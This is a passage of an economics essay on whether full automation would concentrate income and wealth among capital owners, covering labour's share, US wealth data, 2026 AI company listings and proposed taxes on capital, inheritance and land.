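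However, progress fast enough to make chips obsolete within a few years would probably also raise output. If it tripled what the economy could produce from the same inputs, the lowest possible return would rise from 12 to about 37 per cent, which would keep returns above even the higher rate investors require indefinitely. Albrecht is right that an elasticity above 1 is not enough by itself, but his figures don't show where the process would stop.

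Albrecht also describes a way for labour's share to reach zero without endless accumulation of capital. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, he writes, labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. The formula doesn't imply this. With perfect substitution, output is A · [a·K + (1−a)·L], so each worker adds as much as before, and labour's share shrinks because machines produce more. An hour of work becomes worthless only if the machine that does the same job becomes very cheap.

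It would make a large difference to ordinary people if capital's share stopped short of 100 per cent. If capital took 80 per cent of income in an economy ten times the size of today's, workers would together earn more than three times what they do now. Most people could then still live on wages, if the work was spread widely enough.

### Owners who lose their customers

If workers have no wages, who would buy what the machines make? Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, builds a model in which this problem hurts some owners. Consumers buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities up to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has an owner who can make it by a modern method, which uses less basic labour than the traditional one but needs a team of skilled staff. The team is a fixed cost, worth paying only if enough people can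 afford the good.

AI then replaces the skilled staff. Every owner saves money, but the skilled workers lose the pay that made them middle class, and all workers now earn the same basic wage. Owners who make necessities keep their customers and earn more than before, while those who make luxuries can lose their whole market.

A tax on profits, paid out equally as a basic income, can bring some of those customers back. Suppose the basic wage is 100 and each good sells for 10 but costs 4 to make with the modern method. Without a tax, people buy 10 goods each, and the owners make 6 on each good, or 60 per customer. With a 50 per cent tax, the payments let people buy about 14 goods. The owner of the twelfth good, who had no sales before, now makes 3 per customer after tax. The owner of the first good makes 3 instead of 6, and total profits after tax fall from 60 to about 43 per customer. So owners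 of luxuries may want a basic income, or even limits on AI, while owners of necessities have reason to resist both. When Saint-Paul lets the owners compete to buy influence over the tax, the owners of necessities prevail and there is no redistribution.

This is a good reason to doubt that all owners would gain from automation, but a weaker objection to the premise that capital would take nearly all income. The model assumes that people keep a basic wage, which full automation would also remove, and that owners are too few for their purchases to matter. Very rich owners could spend their income on land, luxuries for one another, or more robots and data centres. Factories making cheap clothes might close for lack of customers while chip factories expanded, but the income would still go to owners.

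### What AI does now, and what workers get

AI is still far from doing all the work in the economy, though there is no single reliable figure for the share of tasks it does. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and measures how often its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system managed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the test came out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent about eight months later, roughly twice the score of the next best model. Progress has been very fast, and newer models have come out since. But Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*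 that the projects in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

Anthropic's figures for actual use look higher because they count a task if somebody has used Claude for it, even if most people in that job still do it themselves. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that in about 49 per cent of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index primitives* gives a figure of 36 per cent in data from January 2025. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a representative survey of American workers, calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations, but for most tasks fewer than half of the workers who do them use it.

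Labour's share of income has fallen, at least in the United States. In the non-farm business sector, it was 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). This series leaves out owner-occupied housing, so the rent that homeowners save cannot explain the fall. By a broader measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which American workers received less than half.

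It is much less clear that AI is responsible. Most of the decline came before AI could do much office work. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The data company Haver Analytics uses a version of the labour share that excludes taxes on production and imports. This measure fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, but the company, using data up to early 2026, says of a further fall caused by AI that "it hasn't happened yet". Excluding these taxes matters because higher import duties can lower the ordinary labour share even though the money goes to the government, not to owners.

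Americans worked 0.2 per cent more hours in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent and output per hour by 2.1 per cent. Total output grew, but labour's share of it fell by 1.6 per cent, or about 0.9 percentage points, according to the FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). If the share kept falling by 0.9 points a year, it would not reach zero until the 2080s, so capital would take nearly all income within the next few decades only if the decline became much faster.

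## Who owns capital now, and is a small holding enough?

At today's returns, most households own far too little to live on without wages, even in the United States. That falls short of the second premise of the owner-class argument, which, applied to private wealth, is that nearly every household already owns enough. Much higher returns on capital would bring many households closer to living on what they own, but only if they held the right assets.

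### Wealth and shares in the United States

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys families' finances every three years. In 2025 the median family had a net worth (everything it owned minus its debts) of $215,900, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). The mean was $1,241,500, nearly six times as much, because a small number of very wealthy families raise the average.

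The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that incomes became slightly more equal over those years, but wealth did not. Median net worth fell by 6 per cent among the bottom fifth of earners and rose by 31 per cent among the top tenth. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) puts the top tenth's median at $3.6 million. The top 1 per cent of households owned 31.7 per cent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, according to CBS News. The bottom 90 per cent owned about the same amount.

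Shares are even more concentrated. The bottom half of households held 1.1 per cent of them in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. Stocks made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025 (Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026)), or roughly $57 trillion. The bottom half's portion would be about $630 billion, or less than $5,000 per adult, excluding pension rights. A 4 per cent return would give each adult under $200 a year. The richest 0.1 per cent held $13.3 trillion in shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, about twenty times as much as the whole bottom half.

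The quarterly figures are less certain than they look. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that they divide national totals using the survey held every three years, and that figures for quarters after the latest survey are forecasts. The figures used here date from June 2026, four months before the 2025 survey came out.

Trammell and Patel give the United States a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that later went offline. Official figures imply a wealth Gini of at least 0.68, which is consistent with both estimates. In those figures, the top 1 per cent and the bottom 90 per cent each own about 32 per cent of wealth, and the gap between median and mean wealth implies that the bottom half owns no more than 9 per cent.

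For shares, they found no direct estimate, so they calculated one from the holdings of four groups. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of households owned 54 per cent of public shares, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini would be 0.90. This figure is a lower bound, despite their caution that it is not, because replacing people's holdings with their group's average can only make a distribution more equal.

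They also say that 42 per cent of Americans held no stock in 2022, and that this share had been falling. The first figure matches the official survey, but the share has since risen. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that the share of families owning stock in any form, including through funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58 per cent in 2022 to 56 per cent in 2025. Only 19 per cent owned individual shares outright, and half of those families held $30,000 or less in them.

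The claim that about 25 per cent of Americans have no net wealth is harder to verify, since it depends on what counts as wealth. The exact number hardly matters for the owner-class argument, because a family with $2,000 in the bank has positive wealth but couldn't live on it for more than a few weeks.

Age explains part of the gap. US households headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* *Young Adults Hold a Shrinking Share of the Nation's Wealth* (Walsh, 2026) reports that seniors hold 46 per cent of the nation's wealth and young adults 2 per cent. Many young people would normally catch up by saving from their pay. If full automation came first, they would have only what they had already saved and whatever they inherited.

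The United States is more unequal than other developed countries, but Trammell and Patel note, following Piketty, that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record. A worldwide measure would also have to include the gaps between rich and poor countries.

### Houses and shares

Suppose every American held the same kind of asset, such as units in a fund that owned all the world's capital. As capital's share of income approached 100 per cent, the income Gini would rise to the wealth Gini, about 0.75. That would already exceed the highest national income Gini on record, which was 0.63 in South Africa in 2014, according to Trammell and Patel.

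The real result would probably be worse, because richer and poorer people own different things. About two thirds of American families owned their home in 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to benefit from automation. It isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want it. Most of its value comes from a building that wears out or from being near other people. The land is often worth little. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

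Companies would do much better. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from an index fund to rise, and the profits of new AI businesses to rise further, but few ordinary savers can invest in those businesses while they are private. It is also hard to predict which companies will gain most. Most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to move, and companies that use AI may likewise gain more than those that build it.

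Share prices could fall while dividends rose. A share that pays $4 a year is worth $100 to an investor who wants a 4 per cent return. If the dividend triples to $12 but investors can now get 20 per cent elsewhere, the share is worth only $60. An owner who keeps it has three times the income, while one who has to sell loses 40 per cent.

The same calculation gives a much worse result for a house, because the rent it saves does not triple. A house that saves its owner $12,000 a year in rent is worth $300,000 at a 4 per cent return and $60,000 at 20 per cent. If the family still owes $150,000 on it, selling at the lower value would leave them $90,000 in debt. They would do better to stay, especially with a cheap fixed-rate mortgage, if they could keep up the payments.

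### The holding needed to live on

A household that owns W and earns a yearly return r, after inflation and depreciation, has an income of rW. To live on this without using up the holding, it needs rW to cover its yearly spending, C. The smallest holding that works is therefore

W = C / r

To spend $40,000 a year from investment returns, a person needs $1 million at a 4 per cent return, $400,000 at 10 per cent or $200,000 at 20 per cent. Trammell and Patel think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent, which would make a return of 20 per cent plausible.

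The table applies the formula to four households. The first three want to spend $40,000 a year. The fourth, in a poor country, wants to spend $3,000 and has savings of $2,000. The split of the median family's wealth between its house and its investments is illustrative, as are the figures for the poor country.

| | Invested | Income at 4% | Income at 20% | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median US family, everything in shares | $215,900 | $8,636 | $43,180 | 19% |
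| Median US family, $150,000 of it in a house | $65,900 | $2,636 | $13,180 | 61% |
| Renter with no savings | $0 | $0 | $0 | None is enough |
| Household in a poor country | $2,000 | $80 | $400 | 150% |

At a 20 per cent return, the median American family would just about join the owner class if all its wealth were in shares. With most of its wealth in a house, its investments would provide only a third of the income it needs. The house does lower C. If it saves the family $12,000 a year in rent, the family needs $28,000 from its investments instead of $40,000, but that still takes a return of 42 per cent. The median household headed by someone over 75 would need a return of only about 8 per cent if all its wealth were invested, and many such households also have pensions.

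No return is high enough for the renter. The household in the poor country has a much lower target but is further from it. It may also own a small farm, which would feed it but pay for little else.

### If machines bid up land and energy

The formula treats C as fixed, but automation would change prices. Suppose a household now spends $40,000 a year, with $10,000 going to land and energy, mainly through its rent and bills, and $30,000 to everything else. If machines make everything else 90 per cent cheaper and the price of land and energy stays the same, the household can buy the same things for $13,000 a year. At a 20 per cent return, it needs a holding of $65,000.

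However, robot factories, data centres and solar panels also need land and energy. If this competition raised land and energy prices tenfold, the same purchases would cost $103,000 a year and the household would need a holding of $515,000. It could move somewhere smaller, but there is a limit to how far it can cut back on space, heat and food. If those prices rose more than 3.7-fold, its present way of life would cost more than it does today, even though almost everything else had become nearly free.

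The homeowner is better placed than the investor only in this respect. A house on its own plot protects the family from the rising rents that renters would face, and the plot could become valuable even in a place where nobody would want the building.

Trammell and Patel think this squeeze is probably a long way off. About 5 per cent of the world's income now goes to natural resources, not counting the value urban land gets from being near people, and that share shows few signs of rising. They expect it to approach 100 per cent only if machines eventually fill the world. Local shortages could come sooner, since households pay local prices for rent and electricity.

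### Small holdings in a much richer world

Barnett and colleagues would reply that even a small holding could be enough in a far richer world. At a starting return of 4 per cent, a household needs $1 million of shares to spend $40,000 a year. If the income from each existing share rose tenfold, $100,000 of today's shares would be enough. The household would need $10,000 of today's shares if that income rose 100-fold, and $1,000 if it rose 1,000-fold. In the last case, nearly every American family that owns any stock would be comfortable.

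In *Dos Capital*, a blog post replying to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people should care about comfort and that absolute consumption matters most. He thinks anyone offered a thousand times their present wealth and freedom from ageing should accept happily, even if other people own galaxies. But Patel thinks such gaps would be hard to justify even if everybody had millions a year. Mowshowitz also cites a *Nature* review of many studies, which concluded that economic inequality does not in itself mean poor well-being or mental health. The review is limited evidence about a world where some people own galaxies, because the societies studied were far more equal and most people in them could earn a living.

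Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether a household can support itself, because the formula includes the household's own spending but not anyone else's wealth. The gap between rich and poor matters when both want the same scarce thing, such as a flat in the middle of a city, because the wealth of the rich then raises C for everyone. Mowshowitz also accepts that the gap is worrying because great wealth tends to turn into power.

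But the reply about tiny holdings assumes that m would be large and that the growth would come soon enough. Existing shares would miss much of the growth if it came from new machines. Wages might also collapse before the boom. The median family in the table, with $65,900 outside its house, would spend all of it in about twenty months at $40,000 a year. If m had only reached 2 by then, the later gains would go to whoever had bought the family's shares.

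About 44 per cent of American families own no shares that could grow in value. Mowshowitz argues that if the work of people without capital is worth nothing, they will depend on some form of charity, public or private, or die. He thinks a very small tax could support all of them in a world made rich by full automation.

### Countries with little capital

Over the past 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' large supply of underused labour. A poor country can import modern equipment and methods and quickly make its workers more productive, while a rich country has to wait for new inventions. They cite a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who point out that this catch-up growth ends when capital can easily replace labour. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly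 in proportion to the capital per person it started with.

A simple example shows how large the change could be. Imagine two countries with the same technology, one of which has 20 times as much capital per person as the other. If labour and capital combine in the Cobb–Douglas way and capital gets 35 per cent of income, output per person in the rich country is only 2.9 times as high. An extra machine earns about seven times as much in the poor country, where workers are short of equipment, so investors have good reason to build there. (Real returns differ much less, partly because technology is not the same everywhere.)

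Under full automation, a machine produces as much in one country as in the other and needs no local workers. The rich country's income per person is now 20 times as high, and investors have no special reason to send machines to the poor one. The poor country also can't get rich just by importing cheap AI services, because it has to sell something to pay for them, and it used to sell mostly the work of its people.

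Countries with valuable natural resources have another way to grow. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of the oil there, not the local labour. But Trammell and Patel observe that even if the poorest countries owned every natural resource on Earth, the income from those resources would be only about 5 per cent of world income. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

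Five per cent of a world economy ten times the size of today's would equal half of everything the world now earns. So poor countries that kept their resources might become far better off even while falling much further behind, which is Mowshowitz's point about absolute living standards applied to nations. Poor countries with few resources could not rely on this gain.

### Britain and a foreign AI owner

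Rich countries could have a version of the same problem if the best AI systems belonged to companies elsewhere. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, includes the ownership of automation's profits in the return that households receive:

R = r + θ × Π / K

Here r is the ordinary return on capital, Π is the extra profit from automation, K is the capital stock and θ is the fraction of the extra profit that goes to the country's own households. If r is 5 per cent and the extra profit is 10 per cent of the capital stock, households earn 15 per cent on their capital when they receive all of the extra profit and 7 per cent when they receive a fifth of it. To earn $40,000 a year, a household would need about $267,000 of capital in the first case and about $571,000 in the second.

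In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, automation leaves total household consumption lower than it would have been without it. Consumption rises in a more favourable scenario with broader ownership and larger productivity gains. Bayraktar places the present American economy near the boundary between the two. The scenarios also differ in how exposed workers are and how fast old equipment becomes obsolete, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in consumption comes from ownership.

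*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a possible future for Britain over several centuries. A foreign company owns the AI that British firms use and charges them a licence fee well above the cost of running it. The fee is a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, or about 13 per cent of national output. The company uses this income to buy British assets. If a country's capital is worth three years' output, a fee of that size could buy over 4 per cent of that capital each year. Without new taxes, foreigners end up with about 70 per cent of Britain's capital in the simulation.

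Measured wealth inequality within Britain is lower in this case than when the AI has a British owner, with a Gini of 0.54 instead of 0.60. This is because the people collecting the fee live abroad and aren't counted in the British statistics, not because ordinary people have more.

The 70 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the foreign company can spend its fees only on British assets. If it spent them all on British goods instead, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, but Britain would have less left to invest and its output would be roughly 25 to 30 per cent lower. The realistic outcome lies between these extremes. The paper calls its assumption of a constant fee conservative, because the company might gain pricing power as firms came to depend on it. If the fee rises with automation, foreign ownership reaches 82 per cent in one version and over 95 per cent in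 others.

The outcome depends most on whether a foreign company could keep charging such a fee for decades. The paper assumes the size of the fee, and the leading AI companies were still losing money when it came out. In a simpler version with no licence fee, foreigners start with 60 per cent of the country's capital and have less than 5 per cent after about 170 years, because domestic savers and the state gradually buy them out. In reality, competition from cheap rival models could shrink the fee. British households would then keep more of the capital, though in the simulation they do not share it equally.

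## Would ownership concentrate over time?

The third premise of the owner-class argument is that if every family entered full automation with enough shares to live on, this wealth would stay widely spread. It would if everyone's holdings grew at the same rate, since each family would then keep the same fraction of the total. But even a small difference in growth rates, if it lasted a few generations, could leave the group whose holdings grew faster with most of a society's wealth.

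### How small differences compound

Once wages have disappeared, a family's wealth grows at the rate s × r, where r is the return on its capital and s is the fraction of that return it saves. A family that earns 10 per cent a year and spends half of it gets 5 per cent richer each year. Trammell and Patel write that inequality would stop rising after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. Incomes would still be extremely unequal, because wealth is so unequal to begin with.

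Now suppose one group owns 10 per cent of all wealth, earns 10 per cent a year and saves four fifths of it, so that its wealth grows by 8 per cent. Everyone else earns the same return but saves only half, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent. After t years, the group's share is

share = 0.1 × 1.08^t / (0.1 × 1.08^t + 0.9 × 1.05^t)

The middle column of the table gives the results. The column to its left has a smaller gap in growth rates. In the column to its right, saving habits are the same but everyone's return doubles to 20 per cent, as it might under full automation.

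| Years | 6% against 5% | 8% against 5% | 16% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25 | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| 50 | 15% | 31% | 61% |
| 100 | 22% | 65% | 96% |
| 200 | 43% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The group takes 78 years to own half of everything at the lower return and 41 years at the higher one, even though no one saves a larger share of their income.

The other families don't get poorer. In the middle column, their wealth grows about 131-fold over the century, even as their share of the total falls from 90 to 35 per cent. This kind of concentration threatens ordinary people's power more than their living standards.

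Families with barely enough are in more danger. A household with $200,000 that earns a 20 per cent return and spends $40,000 a year has nothing left to reinvest. An unexpected bill of $40,000 would cut its annual income to $32,000, and unless it then spent less, it would run out of money in the ninth year. Today such a household could rebuild its savings from wages, but under full automation it would have no wages to save.

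### Saving, scale and risk

Piketty thought the rich save a larger fraction of their income because they need less of it for necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since saving rates keep rising all the way up the income scale, well past the point where anyone worries about groceries. For their argument the reason hardly matters. If some people persistently save more than others, those people will eventually be among the richest. (AI systems, if the law let them own property, might be the most patient savers of all.)

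Larger fortunes can also earn higher returns, because some costs of investing are fixed. Investigating a new company properly might cost $50,000, which is trivial for an investor with $100 million but half the savings of someone with $100,000. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned very high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment.

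In principle, small savers could get round this by pooling their money. Trammell and Patel observe that, without obstacles, people would want to hand all their capital to a few big investors in exchange for a proportional share of the returns. Everyone would then earn the same rate of return, so scale would no longer widen the gaps in wealth, although a few people would make all the decisions. In practice, pooling is less attractive because savers have to pay fees and trust a manager without being able to check what the fund is doing.

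Frictions like these could divide people into two lasting groups. Suppose the best investments take a minimum of $1 million and return 8 per cent, while everything else returns 5 per cent. Nobody can borrow to reach the minimum, because lenders doubt they would be repaid. Someone with $100,000 who spent nothing would need 47 years to reach it, and someone who lived on the income never would. If the minimum rose by 5 per cent a year as the economy grew, even the saver who spent nothing would never reach it. At present a surgeon or an engineer can reach such a minimum by saving out of a good salary.

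Attitudes to risk also affect how fast wealth grows. An investor might repeatedly stake a fixed share of her wealth on a bet that doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise. If she stakes 5 per cent each round, she can expect her wealth to grow by about 0.9 per cent a round in the long run. Staking 20 per cent raises this to 2 per cent. If she stakes half, her wealth shrinks by about 3 per cent a round, even though the odds favour her, because it takes a 100 per cent gain to undo a 50 per cent loss. The Kelly rule is a formula for the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is 20 per cent.

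Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved the same fraction and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own nearly everything. Cautious families would fall behind slowly, and reckless ones would go broke. AI would remove one source of difference, since anyone with the same budget could buy the same investment advice, but it wouldn't make a family with modest savings as willing to take risks as a family with a hundred times as much.

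### Private companies and the 2026 listings

New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and a small group of investors can own them. Trammell and Patel estimate that the share of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Like earlier research, they attribute this mainly to intangibles, such as unpatented technology, which outsiders find hard to value. A company that explains its technology well enough to reassure small investors may also reveal it to competitors.

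Founders currently limit the concentration this causes, because a new entrepreneur can take a large part of a fortune that would otherwise go entirely to people who were already rich. Under full automation the entrepreneur would be an AI system, and the founder's share would go to whoever already owned it.

When Trammell and Patel published their essay in December 2025, Americans could not use a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account, to invest directly in the leading AI start-ups. Two stock-market listings have partly changed that. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected up to 20 per cent of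 the shares on offer to go to ordinary investors, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in most listings. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 could start buying the shares within weeks, but the more popular S&P 500 requires at least 12 months of trading first.

The listings widened access late and only slightly, and not at all for families without savings. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $17.0 billion, all while the company was private. By the time the public could buy shares, it was worth more than $1 trillion. A figure in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) implies that the company sold only about 7 per cent of itself. If ordinary investors received a fifth of that, they would own about 1.5 per cent of the company.

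Access also affected the price investors paid. Those who received shares in the offering paid $83 each, while those who bought when trading opened paid $111.50. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended the day at just over $97, so the first group had gained 17 per cent and the second had lost 13 per cent. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, quotes an analyst at the data company PitchBook who calls small investors' money "less sensitive to price". That gives a company a reason to attract small investors that has little to do with sharing the gains.

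Still, the listings count against any simple forecast that the best AI companies will stay private. Trammell and Patel's own reasoning helps explain why these companies list. Companies accept the costs of going public to reach a much larger pool of money, and building AI takes a great deal of money. If a few people eventually owned nearly everything, the public would have little money to add, and listing would hardly be worth the cost. Governments could counter this concentration by making it cheaper to list, taxing private companies more heavily, or letting banks invest ordinary deposits in a wider range of assets.

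### What wages used to do

Rich families have saved more and earned higher returns than others for centuries, yet they haven't come to own everything. One reason is that, as long as machines needed workers, owners who built more machines to get richer also raised everyone else's pay.

Wages also let people without capital acquire some. A worker who starts with nothing and saves $6,000 a year at a 5 per cent return has about $725,000 after 40 years. Full automation would remove both effects, so differences in saving and returns would build up for as long as property rights lasted.

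Wages could rise or fall before then. In a July speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI might benefit lower- and middle-income workers most, or might eliminate some of their jobs while increasing the income and wealth of richer people (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). In the second case, ownership would start to concentrate well before machines could do everything.

### Inheritance

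If young people had no wages to save, their wealth would depend on how much their parents owned, how many children shared it, and how much of it the parents handed over. Parents who lived much longer might also hand it over much later. Trammell and Patel describe a possible world in which people are many times richer in their last two or three decades than at any time before.

Large families divide a fortune, but growth can easily outpace the division. At 8 per cent a year, wealth grows tenfold in 30 years. Three children who shared it equally would each have more than three times what their parents started with.

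Family fortunes have more often ended because an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel expect that rich families would guard against this with trusts that pay descendants an income without letting them spend the capital. Charitable foundations could grow similarly. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which leaves little room for growth when returns are 5 or 6 per cent. A foundation that earned 20 per cent could meet this requirement and still double in size every five years.

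### A progressive tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose the same remedy as Piketty, a worldwide tax on capital at rates that rise with wealth. People with small holdings might pay nothing, while those with the largest fortunes would pay a few per cent of their wealth every year. In the example of 8 per cent growth against 5 per cent, an annual tax of about 2.8 per cent on the faster group's wealth would hold its share at 10 per cent, and a higher rate would reduce it. Whether voters could still impose such a tax is a separate problem.

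That rate looks low, but it assumes that the rich keep saving as before. If they spent more instead, the damage could be much greater than it would be today. In a standard growth model where capital gets 35 per cent of income and technology drives growth, cutting the economy's saving rate by a fifth would eventually leave output about 11 per cent lower than otherwise, but still growing at the old rate. In an economy that grows just by building more machines, the same cut would slow growth. If growth fell from 10 to 8 per cent a year, output after 50 years would be 60 per cent lower, and the gap would keep widening.

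Albrecht thinks the tax could also hurt the people it is supposed to help, if some of them still have jobs. Savers who insist on a certain after-tax return will stop paying for new machines until the pre-tax return rises enough to make up for the tax. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less.

Suppose, for example, that savers require a 5 per cent annual return after tax, machines lose 10 per cent of their value a year, and production is Cobb–Douglas, with 35 per cent of income going to capital. Without a tax, each machine has to earn 15 per cent of its price a year. A 50 per cent tax on income from capital, after depreciation, raises that to 20 per cent. Firms end up with 36 per cent fewer machines, and wages fall by 14 per cent. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would be about 3 per cent worse off than before the tax. An agreement between governments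 would not prevent this, because people can avoid the tax by saving less as well as by moving their money abroad.

The example assumes that nobody will save for a lower return, which Albrecht treats as a benchmark, not an established fact. If some people accepted one, owners would bear part of the tax. His objection also weakens as automation advances. Once wages are close to zero, the tax can hardly reduce them further, so people who own nothing get more from a taxed machine than from an untaxed one, although the tax would still slow growth. A heavy capital tax is therefore a worse idea during the transition than after it.

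### Why capital could leave faster

A country that taxes capital on its own risks losing it. Factories rarely move, but investors can let the old ones wear out and build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $1 million of machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax on capital. She leaves her existing machines where they are but reinvests all her profits in the other country. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 20 per cent, this takes just over two years. The shift would be even faster if equipment wore out or became obsolete quickly.

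Automation would also give investors more places to put their capital. Factories today need workers, often skilled ones, which limits how much capital a small tax haven can use. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere with energy and materials. Trammell and Patel suggest that investors might even put productive capital in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

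Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening a 30 per cent tax on American payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked because Switzerland depended on the United States far more than the reverse. If growth depended mainly on capital, a country that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

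Mowshowitz is less worried about enforcement on Earth. He points out that governments already know how to restrict movements of capital, and that powerful countries can impose their will on weaker ones. But he thinks wealth taxes today drive away the people who would pay them, along with their capital. These views are compatible, because one state acting alone could lose its tax base, while a few major powers acting together might keep theirs if they all cared more about the revenue than about attracting one another's factories.

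### Taxing consumption, inheritance or land

A tax on consumption would avoid much of the damage to saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10 per cent by investing it for a year. If the government takes half of everything she spends, she can have $50 worth of goods now or $55 worth next year, so she still earns 10 per cent by waiting. If it instead takes half of her investment income, she earns only 5 per cent. Trammell and Patel accept that, in a simple economy that grows by accumulating capital, a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone would not distort anyone's choices.

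But the tax would not stop wealth from concentrating. A billionaire who spends $10 million a year would pay tax only on that $10 million and keep accumulating the rest. She might also put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate.

An inheritance tax does reach the fortune itself. Trammell and Patel favour it partly because people seem to care less about what their heirs will have than about what they can spend themselves. They cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than a tax on the living would. But the rate would have to be high. In the example of 8 per cent growth against 5 per cent, offsetting the faster growth would take a tax of about 57 per cent if inheritances were 30 years apart, and about 82 per cent if they were 60 years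 apart. Mowshowitz expects that in such an advanced world the very rich would not die at all, which would leave no inheritances to tax.

A big advantage of taxing land is that nobody can move it abroad and the tax doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But the tax can't exceed what the land earns, because nobody would want to own a plot that brings in $1,000 a year and is taxed $1,100. Excluding urban land, the tax could therefore raise at most the roughly 5 per cent of income that goes to natural resources.

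Even so, if American output rose tenfold and the government could collect 5 per cent of it from land and other resources, it could pay every adult about $59,000 a year. Most people could live on that. The owners of everything else would keep the other 95 per cent, so a land tax could raise living standards much more than it reduced inequality.

Trammell and Patel also consider making the rich spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as foundations have to. Mowshowitz objects that this would cause enormous waste, and that spending is hard to define once people have a reason to disguise investments as purchases. For poorer families, a limit on how fast they could spend their capital might be more useful. It would protect them from running out, but it would also stop them from deciding for themselves when they needed the money.

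### Unequal wealth and unequal consumption

Perhaps none of this is necessary. Mowshowitz reports a reply to Trammell and Patel in which the economist Tom Holden argues that inequality in consumption matters, not inequality in ownership. While a fortune stays invested in robot factories, its owner isn't using it to live better than anyone else, and the goods those factories make may go to other people.

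The compounding example shows how far shares of wealth and consumption can differ. With a 10 per cent return, the group spends 2 per cent of its wealth each year, while everyone else spends 5 per cent. After a century the group owns 65 per cent of the wealth but accounts for only 43 per cent of consumption. Its share of consumption was 4 per cent at the start, so its extra saving delayed the rise in unequal consumption but did not prevent it.

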